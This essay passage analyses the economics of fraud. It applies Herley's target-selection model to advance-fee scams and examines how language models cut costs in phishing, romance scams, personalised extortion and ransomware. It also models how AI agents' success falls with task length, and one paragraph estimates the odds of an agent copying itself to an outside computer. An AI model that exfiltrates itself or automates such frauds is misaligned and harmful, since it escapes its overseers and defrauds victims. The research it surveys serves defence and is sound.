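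The same mistake affects Herley's rule for attackers who can't wait long for a success. Under that rule, the attacker in this example should move to a slope of 500 to find a victim every 20 attempts, but that slope actually produces one every 13.5 attempts on average. A slope of about 320 would be enough, and it would let the attacker pursue 1.1 percent of viable targets instead of 0.6 percent. A patient attacker with plenty of money would pursue 35.8 percent, so Herley was right that a small budget forces an attacker to be much more selective, even though the example exaggerates the danger.

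A 30 percent chance of losing everything is still serious, and the attacker can't easily tell bad luck from a bad plan. If viable people were ten times rarer than the attacker believed, the campaign would lose money on average, and the chance of 500 failures in a row would be 89 percent. That is only about three times the 30 percent chance under a sound plan, so after spending $10,000 the attacker still doesn't know whether to continue.

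### Why the first letter is absurd

Herley applied the model to the old puzzle of why advance-fee fraudsters mention Nigeria when so many people associate it with scams. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51 percent of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 percent named another West African country. By 2011, "Nigerian Scam" was among Google's first suggested completions for "Nigeria". The senders were already inventing dead millionaires and secret deposit boxes, so they could easily have claimed to be in Switzerland. Herley didn't think stupidity could explain their choice, because the fraud requires skilled manipulation, often in a second language.

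Herley starts from the fact that only the replies take the fraudster much work. The fraudster can't observe who is gullible, but can write a letter that only gullible people will answer. Anyone who has seen the story before, looks it up or asks a sensible relative will drop out at once, before the fraudster has done any work on them. The letter therefore serves as the classifier. Herley accepted that a more believable letter would attract more replies and more victims, but argued that it would earn less, because too many of the extra people would write back for weeks and then refuse to pay.

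Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million believable letters bring 1,000 replies and 8 payments, while a million absurd ones bring 100 replies and 5 payments. Each payment is worth $2,000 net, and each exchange that ends without payment costs $20. The believable letters lose $3,840 and the absurd ones make $8,100. The believable letters bring 900 more replies but only 3 more victims, or one per 300 extra replies, and the fraudster needs at least one per 101 to break even. If a failed exchange cost only $2, the believable letters would be more profitable.

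For the explanation to work, following up must be expensive, and the absurd story must drive away a much larger share of the people who would never pay than of those who would. In the example, it drives away over 90 percent of the first group and under 40 percent of the second. Herley had no measurements of either.

### Other explanations for the same letters

This lack of data is the main objection in *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a blog post by Umbres for Cognition and Culture. Herley counted the letters people send, not the ones that succeed. His count would look the same if beginners sent most of the "Nigerian" letters and rarely made money, while a few experienced fraudsters earned far more with other stories.

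Umbres suggests several other reasons why the story might persist. The first fraudsters were presumably Nigerians, and their relatives and friends copied a method that had worked. That would also explain why Nigeria's neighbours come next in Herley's count. Local contacts may also matter, because some victims travel to check that the deal is genuine. Umbres had heard of one who met a fake minister in real government offices, which a Nigerian gang would find hard to arrange in Romania. Nigeria may also suit the story because people abroad associate it with both oil wealth and corruption.

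There is good evidence that scammers copy scripts. ScamSurvivors' *Monkey see monkey do* reproduces two almost identical scam emails sent nearly six years apart, and warns against thinking of scammers as masterminds when they are probably using someone else's script. F-Secure's *Yahoo Boys inside one of the longest running online crime cultures* describes Nigerian scammers who share ready-made texts they call "formats" through online folders and document sites.

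Copying doesn't rule out Herley's explanation, because a format could spread by saving its users work even if none of them knows why. Herley thought that attackers would usually find their best strategy by trial and error, but his Catch-22 makes that difficult because payments are too rare to compare. In the invented example, a fraudster would have to notice the difference between 5 and 8 payments per million letters, which chance could easily reverse. The difference between 100 and 1,000 replies would be much easier to see. A fraudster might therefore learn that the absurd letter saves a lot of work without learning whether it earns more.

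In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post with the same title as Herley's paper, Ottenheimer disputes the idea that the victims are gullible. He and his mother, an anthropologist, collected and analysed these emails for seven years. They concluded that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners, including professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers, whose success had made them confident that they could handle risk. Many didn't have the money themselves and borrowed or stole it. He thinks mentioning Africa works because it triggers a bias that makes people less wary in a setting they know little about.

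Herley's model can account for victims like these. It requires only that people who answer the absurd letter be more likely to pay than people who answer a believable one, whether they are overconfident bankers or naive pensioners. But Ottenheimer's account differs from Herley's on the effect of the word "Nigeria". If the word attracts people who would have ignored a letter from Switzerland, it brings in additional victims, which explains why fraudsters use it without a theory of false positives. Ottenheimer also calls Herley's argument a tautology, which seems unfair, because the claim that a more believable letter would find more victims and earn less money could turn out to be false.

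Digitopoly's *Why don't scammers say they are from somewhere else?* (2012) offers another possibility. If people see hundreds of obvious scams, a less obvious one may look genuine by comparison. This would benefit the sender of the less obvious letter, so it explains the obvious ones only if the same people send both. The post also notes that obvious scams can attract vigilantes, who reply to waste the fraudster's time. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) calculate that enough decoys of this kind would make scamming unprofitable.

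### What experiments have found

The easiest part of the explanation to test is whether the old letters put most people off. Jakobsson and Yen, in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, showed 107 people eight emails and asked them to name the main risk in each. People recognised the two traditional Nigerian scams more often than any of the other emails, one of them 93 percent of the time. For the emails tailored to their targets, such as replies to a classified advertisement, between 42 and 63 percent of people gave answers that Jakobsson and Yen classed as naive.

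This supports Herley's claim that the traditional letter repels most readers. The experiment doesn't show whether the few who remain are more likely to pay, because nobody was asked for money. People who know they are looking for risks may also notice more than they would in their own inboxes.

Jakobsson and Yen's other experiment suggests that getting few replies has a drawback Herley left out. They sent several hundred old scam messages to accounts they had set up. One Gmail account automatically answered each message with "Thanks!", and 90 percent of the scams reached its inbox. Two others failed to send the replies because of a fault, and only 2 percent of the scams reached their inboxes. This is only weak evidence because there were so few accounts, but if mail filters treat replies as a sign that the sender is trustworthy, a letter that hardly anyone answers will also reach fewer of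 the people who might answer it.

Umbres proposed his own test, finding out where the senders really are. If many people outside Nigeria pretended to be Nigerian despite the inconvenience, they would presumably have a reason other than habit. The closest data come from a different fraud. For *Scambaiter* (2014), Park, Jones and colleagues advertised goods on the classifieds site Craigslist in 2013 for slightly more than they cost new, to put off sensible buyers but not scammers. They received 13,215 scam replies. Typically, the supposed buyer sent a fake payment notice and then asked for the goods.

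To locate the scammers, Park and colleagues put a link to an image in their replies and recorded the internet addresses of the computers that opened it. Of 965 addresses, 50.3 percent were in Nigeria and 37.6 percent in the United States. Because these scammers weren't claiming to be Nigerian, the result can't settle Umbres's question, but it weakens the suggestion that Nigerian fraudsters mention Nigeria because they can't tell any other story. In one exchange, the buyer used the name Cathy and gave a delivery address in California. Almost a quarter of the delivery addresses in the study were in the United States, so at least some groups had accomplices there or used forwarding services.

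The Craigslist fraud also began without an absurd message, usually with a line or two asking whether the item was still for sale. Herley's model suggests an explanation, which Park and colleagues didn't test. Everyone who advertises a phone has one to steal and expects to hear from strangers, so viable targets are probably much more common among sellers than among people who receive a random email, and the scammer has less need to deter unlikely victims from replying. Jakobsson and Yen believe that realistic scams like this are replacing the traditional Nigerian letter.

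Robinson and Edwards tested whether scammers put more work into people who look like good prospects. They built an automated system that answered real fraudsters by email, and randomly assigned each of 296 fraudsters to one of several styles of reply. Some styles imitated a character, such as a kind old woman, a naive young person, a rude middle-aged man or a business professional. The fraudsters engaged significantly more with the old woman than with the control replies. They may have judged her more likely to pay, as Herley's model would predict, or her messages may have been better at keeping a conversation going.

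## What changes when AI does the work each target requires?

Advance-fee fraudsters leave most potential victims alone because every reply takes time to answer, and most people who reply never pay. A chatbot can write the answers. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that this would matter far more than better opening emails. They argued that scammers already got enough replies and were limited by the labour of talking people into sending money. With a chatbot, one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of these conversations at once, in any language.

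If a failed conversation costs almost nothing, the fraudster no longer needs an absurd letter to drive doubters away. Schneier and Raghavan also expected a flexible chatbot with a believable story to fool many people who would laugh at a letter from a Nigerian king's son. Chatbots' tendency to make things up is a serious flaw in most work, but it is less of a problem in fraud, where the con artist has to improvise anyway.

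In Herley's model, making conversation cheaper lowers C, the cost of pursuing somebody who won't pay, while making it more persuasive raises d, the share of people who would pay if pursued.

### What the model predicts

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is viable, each victim brings in $2,000 net, and the attacker has the weakest of Herley's three classifiers, the 90 percent one. If a failed correspondence costs $100, G is 20 times C, and the attacker does best at the point on the ROC curve where the slope is 9,999/20, or about 500. To reach that point, the attacker must set the cutoff 4.3 points above the average score of non-viable people. Only 0.58 percent of viable people and 0.00073 percent of the others score that high.

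Now suppose that a chatbot cuts the cost of a failure to $1, so that G is 2,000 times C. The best slope falls to 5 and the cutoff to 1.79. The average viable person scores 1.81, so the attacker now pursues about 51 percent of viable people. The attacker also pursues 3.6 percent of non-viable people, 5,000 times as many as before. The increase is this large because the old cutoff was far out in the tail of the non-viable people's bell curve, where there were very few of them.

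In a population of a million, the results are:

| Conditions | Victims | People pursued in vain | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 viable, failure costs $100 | 0.6 | 7 | $440 |
| 1 in 10,000 viable, failure costs $1 | 51 | 36,400 | $65,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 viable, failure costs $100 | 105 | 1,090 | $102,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 viable, failure costs $1 | 901 | 300,000 | $1.5 million |

With the chatbot, the attacker's success rate falls from 7.4 percent of the people pursued to 0.14 percent, and spending on failures rises from about $730 to $36,400. The amount wasted per victim falls only from $1,250 to $720, because the attacker uses most of the saving to pursue worse prospects. Profit still grows about 150-fold, so a very low success rate may mean that attempts have become cheap rather than that the attacker is doing badly. There are nearly 90 times as many victims, but 5,000 times as many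 people who have to deal with a scammer without becoming victims, so the change is worse for everybody else than the number of victims suggests.

Schneier and Raghavan's conclusion about doubters needs qualifying, because at this density an attacker would profit from pursuing everyone only if a failed conversation cost less than 20 cents. At higher costs, the attacker would still need to select targets, but could do so much less strictly. In the invented comparison between absurd and believable letters, the believable ones are the better choice once a failed exchange costs less than about $6.70.

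Making victims ten times as common would help the attacker more than making failures a hundred times cheaper, and would bother far fewer people. The claim that chatbots widen the pool of victims is therefore potentially more important than the claim that they make failures cheaper, but Schneier and Raghavan had no measurements to support it. A chatbot could widen the pool by trying several stories in one conversation. This would remove much of the protection that Herley found in variety among victims, because that protection depends on the attacker paying separately for each trick.

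AI could also improve the attacker's classifier by collecting what people have published about themselves. At the old cost of $100 per failure, raising the classifier's accuracy from 90 to 95 percent would let the attacker reach 6.5 percent of viable people, up from 0.6 percent. Building the classifier still requires examples of victims, but cheaper attempts make those easier to get. At this density, finding 100 victims by approaching people at random would take about a million attempts, which would cost $100 million at $100 per failure and $1 million at $1.

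### Experiments with AI-written email

Most experiments have tested the opening message, the stage that Schneier and Raghavan thought mattered less. The early results suggested that AI still needed human help. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 people. Ordinary phishing emails, the control group, had a click rate of 19 to 28 percent. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) gives 37 percent for emails that GPT-4 wrote, 74 percent for emails that experts wrote, and 62 percent for GPT-4's emails after experts had edited them. It also says that 60 percent of people fell for AI-automated phishing, which is much closer to the figure for the edited emails than to the figure for the ones GPT-4 wrote alone.

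By late 2024 the AI no longer needed an editor. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for a person, wrote a profile and then wrote and sent an email based on it. They divided 101 people at random into four groups:

| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing (control) | 12% |
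| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

The tool's profiles were accurate and useful for 88 percent of people and described the wrong person for 4 percent. The team took about 34 minutes per target to do the same research and writing by hand, while the tool cost about 4 cents per email. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

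With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 70 percent. Participants had also signed up at universities, stated their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had more reason than most people to trust a message about their research. But only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity after signing up, and people who never opened the email couldn't click on it.

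The comparison with human experts is not a direct one, because the experts wrote a single email for everybody in their group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. One well-chosen message to a group of students and researchers did as well as about 25 individual ones. Heiding and colleagues doubted that a shared message would work as well on a larger and more varied group, where individual messages should have an advantage.

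Larger field experiments found similar results. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that imitated internal messages on about 9,000 employees of an educational organisation. Those written by AI worked as well as those written by people, and sometimes better. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested about 7,700 people, whom Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) identifies as employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. Czybik's team started with only email addresses and used them to find personal information online. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, personalised messages were clicked nearly three times as often as generic ones and cost about 3 cents each. This is much stronger evidence than an experiment on 101 volunteers, and it suggests that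 personalisation helps even when the attacker starts with very little information.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five models write 17,916 emails based on 200 public Instagram profiles. They put the cost even lower, at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, or under one cent even for the most expensive model. But GPT-4 averaged 553 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 208 of output per email, which comes to about 1.2 cents at the prices they quote. The difference would matter to a spammer, though hardly to an attacker who expects to earn dollars from each success.

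The "success rates", from 60 to 94.3 percent, measure how often each model succeeded in generating an email in 105 attempts, not how often victims fell for one. For ethical reasons, the researchers sent nothing to the people in the profiles. They instead recruited 70 people online to judge emails intended for somebody else. On a scale from 1 to 5, these people rated the AI emails 2.75 for suspiciousness on average, compared with 4.44 for real phishing emails. They found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than harmless office emails.

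This comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, so somebody had already recognised them. Each AI email also mentioned between 17 and 50 names, places and other details, most of them invented, and the intended recipient could often spot false details that a stranger would miss.

### When a few cents is too much

To estimate what the emails might earn, Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35 percent of clicks would lead to money and that each success would bring in $136. The 2.35 percent is the typical rate for legitimate online marketing, which they used because they had no credible figure for phishing. Under these assumptions, about one AI email in 79 succeeds, so the emails are profitable only if the net gain from a success is more than 78 times the cost of an attempt.

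Each email from a human expert was assumed to take half an hour, which costs about $17 at average American wages. To break even, the experts would have to make about $1,340 from each success. An AI email costs 63 cents, including a minute of human time, and breaks even at $49 per success. At $136 per success, only the AI emails are profitable. If only 0.6 percent of clicks led to money, the lowest rate considered, even the AI emails would lose money at American wages, though not at Russian ones.

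The estimate favours AI in one respect, because the experts' half hour of work actually produced an email for a group of 25, which is little more than a minute per person. It also leaves out the work that follows a click. At American wages, three and a half minutes of that work per click would use up the AI's profit in the middle case. At Russian wages, it would take about half an hour. Whether phishing with AI is profitable therefore depends on whether the attacker can also automate the work after the click.

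Building the tool also costs money, which Heiding and colleagues estimated at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. To earn that back at Russian wages, an attacker would have to email about 10,200 people in the middle case and 54,100 if few clicks led to money. They warned that large profits might not last once people and companies adapt.

At 4 cents, a personalised phishing email costs 500 times as much as spam did at $80 per million messages, so Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath went too far when they wrote that full automation would bring the cost down to that of mass email. The attacker also pays for computing on every target, so twice as many targets still cost twice as much. This makes it a very cheap per-target attack in Herley's terms.

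In Herley's comparison with the Storm botnet, $2,800 pays for either 350 million spam messages or an hour's work on each of 386 people. At 4 cents each, the same money buys 70,000 emails personalised by AI. This cuts the spammer's advantage in numbers from about 900,000 to one to 5,000 to one. To match Storm's 28 sales, an attacker using AI needs one sale per 2,500 people, compared with one per 14 for an attacker working manually.

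But personalising a million of Storm's own messages at 3 cents each would have cost $30,000 and, if it tripled sales, added only about $16 of revenue. Tripling the success rate at that price pays only if a generic message already earns at least 1.5 cents on average. An attacker who is after company accounts might well meet that condition, while a seller of cheap pills would not. AI therefore extends careful attacks to many people who were not worth a human's time, but gives senders of the cheapest spam little reason to personalise it.

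### Extortion made to measure

Criminals who have broken into a computer also have to decide how much work to put into each victim. Most ransomware treats everyone alike, encrypting their files and demanding money to restore them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) explain this in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* with a simple model in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Because attacks are expensive to develop, criminals need many victims, too many to study individually. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could let attackers study each victim even at that scale and find out what that person would pay most to protect.

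The test used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The emails have been public for years. Conventional software found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50, but nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found over 600 with an error rate below 5 percent, but processing all the emails with even the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

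Finding a secret that nobody had written down in one place was much more expensive. Given all of one employee's emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred that he was having an affair with a colleague. It was the only model that could do this reliably, and using it on all 150 employees would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that would be $20 per person, whether or not the person had anything to hide. In another test, a model searched a million images from the web at about 1 cent each and found 12 with genuinely sensitive financial information. That is more than $800 per sensitive image, before any attempt to make money from it.

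Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of these attacks were too expensive to use widely, but they expect prices to keep falling. GPT-4o mini, a small model, was over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 at launch, and better at finding passwords. They also argue that unreliability matters little to an attacker, because an attack that fails 10 percent of the time loses only 10 percent of its value. That is true when failures are rare and cheap, but in the image search nearly all of the money went on images that contained nothing useful, so whether the attack was worth making depended on the cost per attempt.

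*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which a language model does the work on the victim's computer, from finding sensitive files to writing a personalized ransom note. The researchers tested it in isolated environments that imitated a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, each containing ten sensitive files. The smaller of two freely available models identified 63 percent of these files on average, and the larger identified 69 percent. Both did much worse on the controller, where the important files looked less obviously private. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers priced at $0.70 with a commercial model.

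Ransomware gangs have preferred large organisations, and the average payment in 2025 exceeded $2 million. Raz and colleagues argue that automation would make smaller victims worth attacking too, which is plausible at 70 cents a run. Infected home computers in rich countries once sold for 10 to 18 cents each, so an attacker buying them at that price would spend about 85 cents per victim, including the run. The attacker would break even if about one in 600 victims paid $500.

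But the prototype starts on a computer that somebody has already broken into, and stops once it has delivered the note. It doesn't negotiate or collect payment. Many owners of home computers have never used the kinds of payment that extortionists demand, and some would need a lot of help to pay. If helping them took a criminal an hour for every ten computers, at the American minimum wage of $7.25, it would add more than 70 cents per computer and nearly double the cost of an attempt.

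### What scammers use AI for

Romance scams come closest to the labour problem that Schneier and Raghavan described. The scammer befriends a stranger online, spends weeks or months building trust, and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside these operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff did nothing but find targets and talk to them.

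These operations choose targets much as Herley's model predicts. The first contact takes little effort, so workers approach many people. In the first few conversations they have to find out each person's job, family situation and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. Workers drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep raising doubts, because weeks of conversation with them would probably earn nothing.

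Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment to test whether AI could handle the conversations. Each participant exchanged text messages every day with two partners, believing both were human, although one was an AI agent. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human and sent it at least 70 percent of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people (46 percent) did so for the AI and about four (18 percent) for the human.

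The result is striking but comes from very few people. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and work under threat. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, which could explain part of the gap. The participants had volunteered for a study of how people form relationships online, so installing an app at a new acquaintance's request carried little risk. The experiment shows that an AI can keep up a friendship by text for a week at least as well as a briefly trained person, but not how many people would hand over their savings.

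Scammers already use AI every day, mostly as an aid to human workers. Gressel and colleagues questioned 34 insiders from mid-2024, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Some operations were testing a system in which one worker handles several conversations at once. None of the insiders described an operation that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

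The main obstacle was cost. Insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model to hold the conversations. AI is usually cheaper than labour, but the gangs don't pay anything like a normal wage. Model prices have been falling, however, and police raids make it increasingly risky to keep a building full of captive workers. Gressel and colleagues expect both to push the gangs towards automation.

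Some expenses and limits would remain even then. Workers set up social media profiles using identity documents that cost $70 to $100, and platforms can close those profiles. When a target is ready to invest, workers must hand the conversation to a senior specialist, because a mistake then could waste weeks of effort. Insiders consistently called this stage too important to leave to a machine. If cheap conversation produced 90 times as many promising targets, as in the example from Herley's model, the gang would need far more specialists or would have to turn most of those targets away. The gang also has to launder the money, and the shortage of money mules can tightly limit a fraud.

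A case from August 2026 also mixed AI and human work. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a Cambodian network it had caught using ChatGPT. Its members ran fake romances, sold fraudulent investments in cryptocurrency and gold, posed as gambling companies and pretended to be police officers collecting fines, often combining elements of these frauds. They also used AI to make images of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI described people operating these false identities with ChatGPT's help, rather than an AI running the frauds alone.

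The case confirms that criminals find AI useful for many kinds of fraud, but the quoted account doesn't include how many people they approached, how many paid or what the work cost. Crime reports can't easily supply that information. According to Heiding and colleagues, the FBI received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023. But ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so scammers couldn't have used it for most of that period.

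## What does one success cost when an AI agent usually fails?

Each success has to pay for the failures that came before it. If an AI agent succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. To see why, call that average A. The attacker always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, which leaves the attacker back at the start and still needing A attempts, so

A = 1 + (1 − p)A,

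which gives A = 1/p. If every attempt costs C, the *cost per success* is C/p. A $2 run that works 1 percent of the time costs $200 per success, and the attack pays if a success brings in more than that. (The break-even rule gives $198 for the same case because it counts the gain after the cost of the successful run.)

An attacker may need far fewer or far more attempts than average. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1 percent success rate, half of all attackers would succeed within 69 attempts, but 37 percent would still have nothing after 100, and one in 20 would have nothing after about 300. Someone who starts with exactly $200, enough for 100 attempts, therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of spending it all without a success.

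### Longer tasks fail more often

An agent's success rate depends heavily on the length of the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures length by how long a human expert would take. It gives agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and fits a curve to the results. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

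Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The time horizon is then a half-life. For a task of length L and an agent with horizon T,

p = 0.5^(L/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks will succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks. It will succeed at 6.25 percent of four-day tasks, so one success at that length takes 16 attempts on average.

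One would expect this if a long task is a chain of steps and failing at any one of them ruins the whole. It would also mean that agents seldom recover from their mistakes. The formula predicts that an agent will succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had measured 15 minutes against a horizon of 59, or about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord offered the rule as a rough description of one set of tasks and didn't know whether it held for others.

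In 2026 Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can change as the task goes on:

p = 0.5^((L/T)^κ).

If the shape value κ is 1, this is Ord's rule. If κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans, and that Ord now thinks the failure rate probably declines.

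With κ at 0.7, a task four times the horizon succeeds about 16 percent of the time and takes about 6 attempts. The gap between the two rules is small for short tasks and enormous for long ones:

| Task length ÷ horizon | Constant failure rate | Average attempts | Declining rate (κ = 0.7) | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 84% | 1.2 | 77% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 32% | 3.1 |
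| 4 | 6.25% | 16 | 16% | 6.2 |
| 8 | 0.39% | 256 | 5.1% | 20 |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 65,536 | 0.8% | 125 |

The curves fit METR's data about equally well because few measurements exist at the task lengths where the curves differ. Those lengths matter most to anyone relying on retries.

They also matter for agents with harmful aims of their own. Take the 50 million ordinary runs in which an agent makes 50 attempts to copy itself to an outside computer. If copying itself is a task eight times as long as the agent's horizon, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent under Ord's rule and 93 percent under Hamilton's, even though both rules are compatible with the same failure record on short tasks.

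Mass attacks largely avoid the drop in success rate that comes with longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, defrauding a thousand people is a short task repeated many times, and adding more targets doesn't lower the success rate on each one. Breaking into one well-defended company, however, may be a long task in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

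### The price of a week's work

Stakenborg turned these curves into costs in February 2026. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive calculator, starts from an agent that takes 80 steps for each hour of human work, at 22 cents a step, and has a five-hour horizon. Its human competitor costs $150 an hour. The user can also add the time that a person spends reviewing each attempt. If r is that time as a share of the task's length, then

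cost per success = L × ($17.60 + r × $150)/p.

With κ at 0.7 and a reviewer who spends a fifth of the task's length on each attempt, the results are:

| Task length | Success rate | Attempts | Computing | Checking | Total | Human doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 38% | 2.6 | $370 | $630 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| 24 hours | 13% | 8 | $3,400 | $5,800 | $9,100 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | 5.1% | 20 | $13,700 | $23,400 | $37,200 | $6,000 |
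| 80 hours | 0.8% | 125 | $176,000 | $300,000 | $476,000 | $12,000 |

When a task doubles in length, the human's cost doubles, but the agent's cost per success rises much faster because each attempt costs more and a larger share of attempts fail. Going from 40 hours to 80 multiplies the agent's cost per success by almost 13.

Checking makes up 63 percent of the agent's cost in every row, because it costs $30 per hour of task length, while computing costs $17.60. Checking costs more than computing whenever the reviewer spends over 12 percent of the task's length on it. At 20 percent, the 40-hour task wouldn't be worthwhile even if computing were free, because checking alone costs nearly four times as much as having a person do the work.

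The model assumes that every failed run uses as much computing as a complete one, but an operator might be able to use less. If the operator could stop each run as soon as it went wrong, a task four times as long as the horizon would need only about a third as much computing under Ord's constant failure rate. Splitting the task into four equal parts and checking each before going on would reduce the computing to an eighth, because each part would take two attempts on average, for a total of 8 horizons' worth of work instead of 64. But the operator would need a cheap way to check unfinished work, and some tasks don't divide neatly.

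The five-hour horizon was soon out of date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

In November 2026, METR published a longer set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Stakenborg had not expected models to finish 40-hour tasks until November 2027.

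If "about a week" means a 40-hour horizon in METR's usual sense of 50 percent success, the 40-hour row changes completely:

| Horizon | Success rate | Attempts | Computing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1% | 20 | $13,700 | $23,400 | $37,200 |
| 40 hours | 50% | 2 | $1,400 | $2,400 | $3,800 |

The agent now costs less than the $6,000 cost of using a human. Even if each step of the newer model cost 50 cents, the total would be $5,600.

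The cost in the new row depends on the horizon, and most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling rate holds up well under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would put the cost anywhere between $2,800 and $6,600, so the agent may not be cheaper than the person.

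A bigger question is whether tasks outside a test are comparable to those in it at all. OpenAI and Google have published data on the work that their own staff give to agents. Faisal reports that the agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that estimates derived from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. With OpenAI's 16 minutes, and κ still at 0.7, Hamilton's formula gives a half-life of about 80 minutes, and a week's work would take some 1,700 attempts instead of two. This applies the formula far beyond the data, but it shows that a cost estimate means little until somebody has measured the agent on the kind of task in question.

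A company won't use an agent that costs more than a person, but an attacker only needs the cost per success, C/p, to be less than a success is worth. A $37,200 intrusion could still be a bargain if it led to a $2 million ransom. An attacker can also skip much of the review a company needs to judge the quality of the work, because a thief may only need to check whether the money arrived.

### Are agents becoming more expensive?

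Longer horizons reduce the number of attempts, but they won't reduce the cost per success if each attempt becomes more expensive at the same rate. In the December 2025 post *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord found "moderate evidence" that this was happening. Ord used a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows with its budget. Extra spending lengthens the horizon a lot at first and then hardly at all. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives an hourly cost to compare with about $120 for a human engineer.

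Hourly costs differed widely between models and rose steeply as each approached its limit. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40. Near their longest horizons, they cost $13 and $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour ones. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, so Ord suspected that part of METR's trend came from spending that would be unsustainable in ordinary use. But the chart covered few models, and the prices for the most expensive ones, which were from OpenAI, were guesses based on an older model's price.

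A reply on LessWrong reanalyzed METR's individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. Among successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon, computing typically cost about 3 percent of what a human would have charged, and that share wasn't rising from one model to the next. Capping the budget at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in horizons. The reply argued that Ord's method counts the cost of long tasks toward short ones. GPT-5's successes at tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, but reaching a horizon of that length on Ord's chart took a budget of over $10 per task, because the horizon also depends on some expensive successes at much longer tasks.

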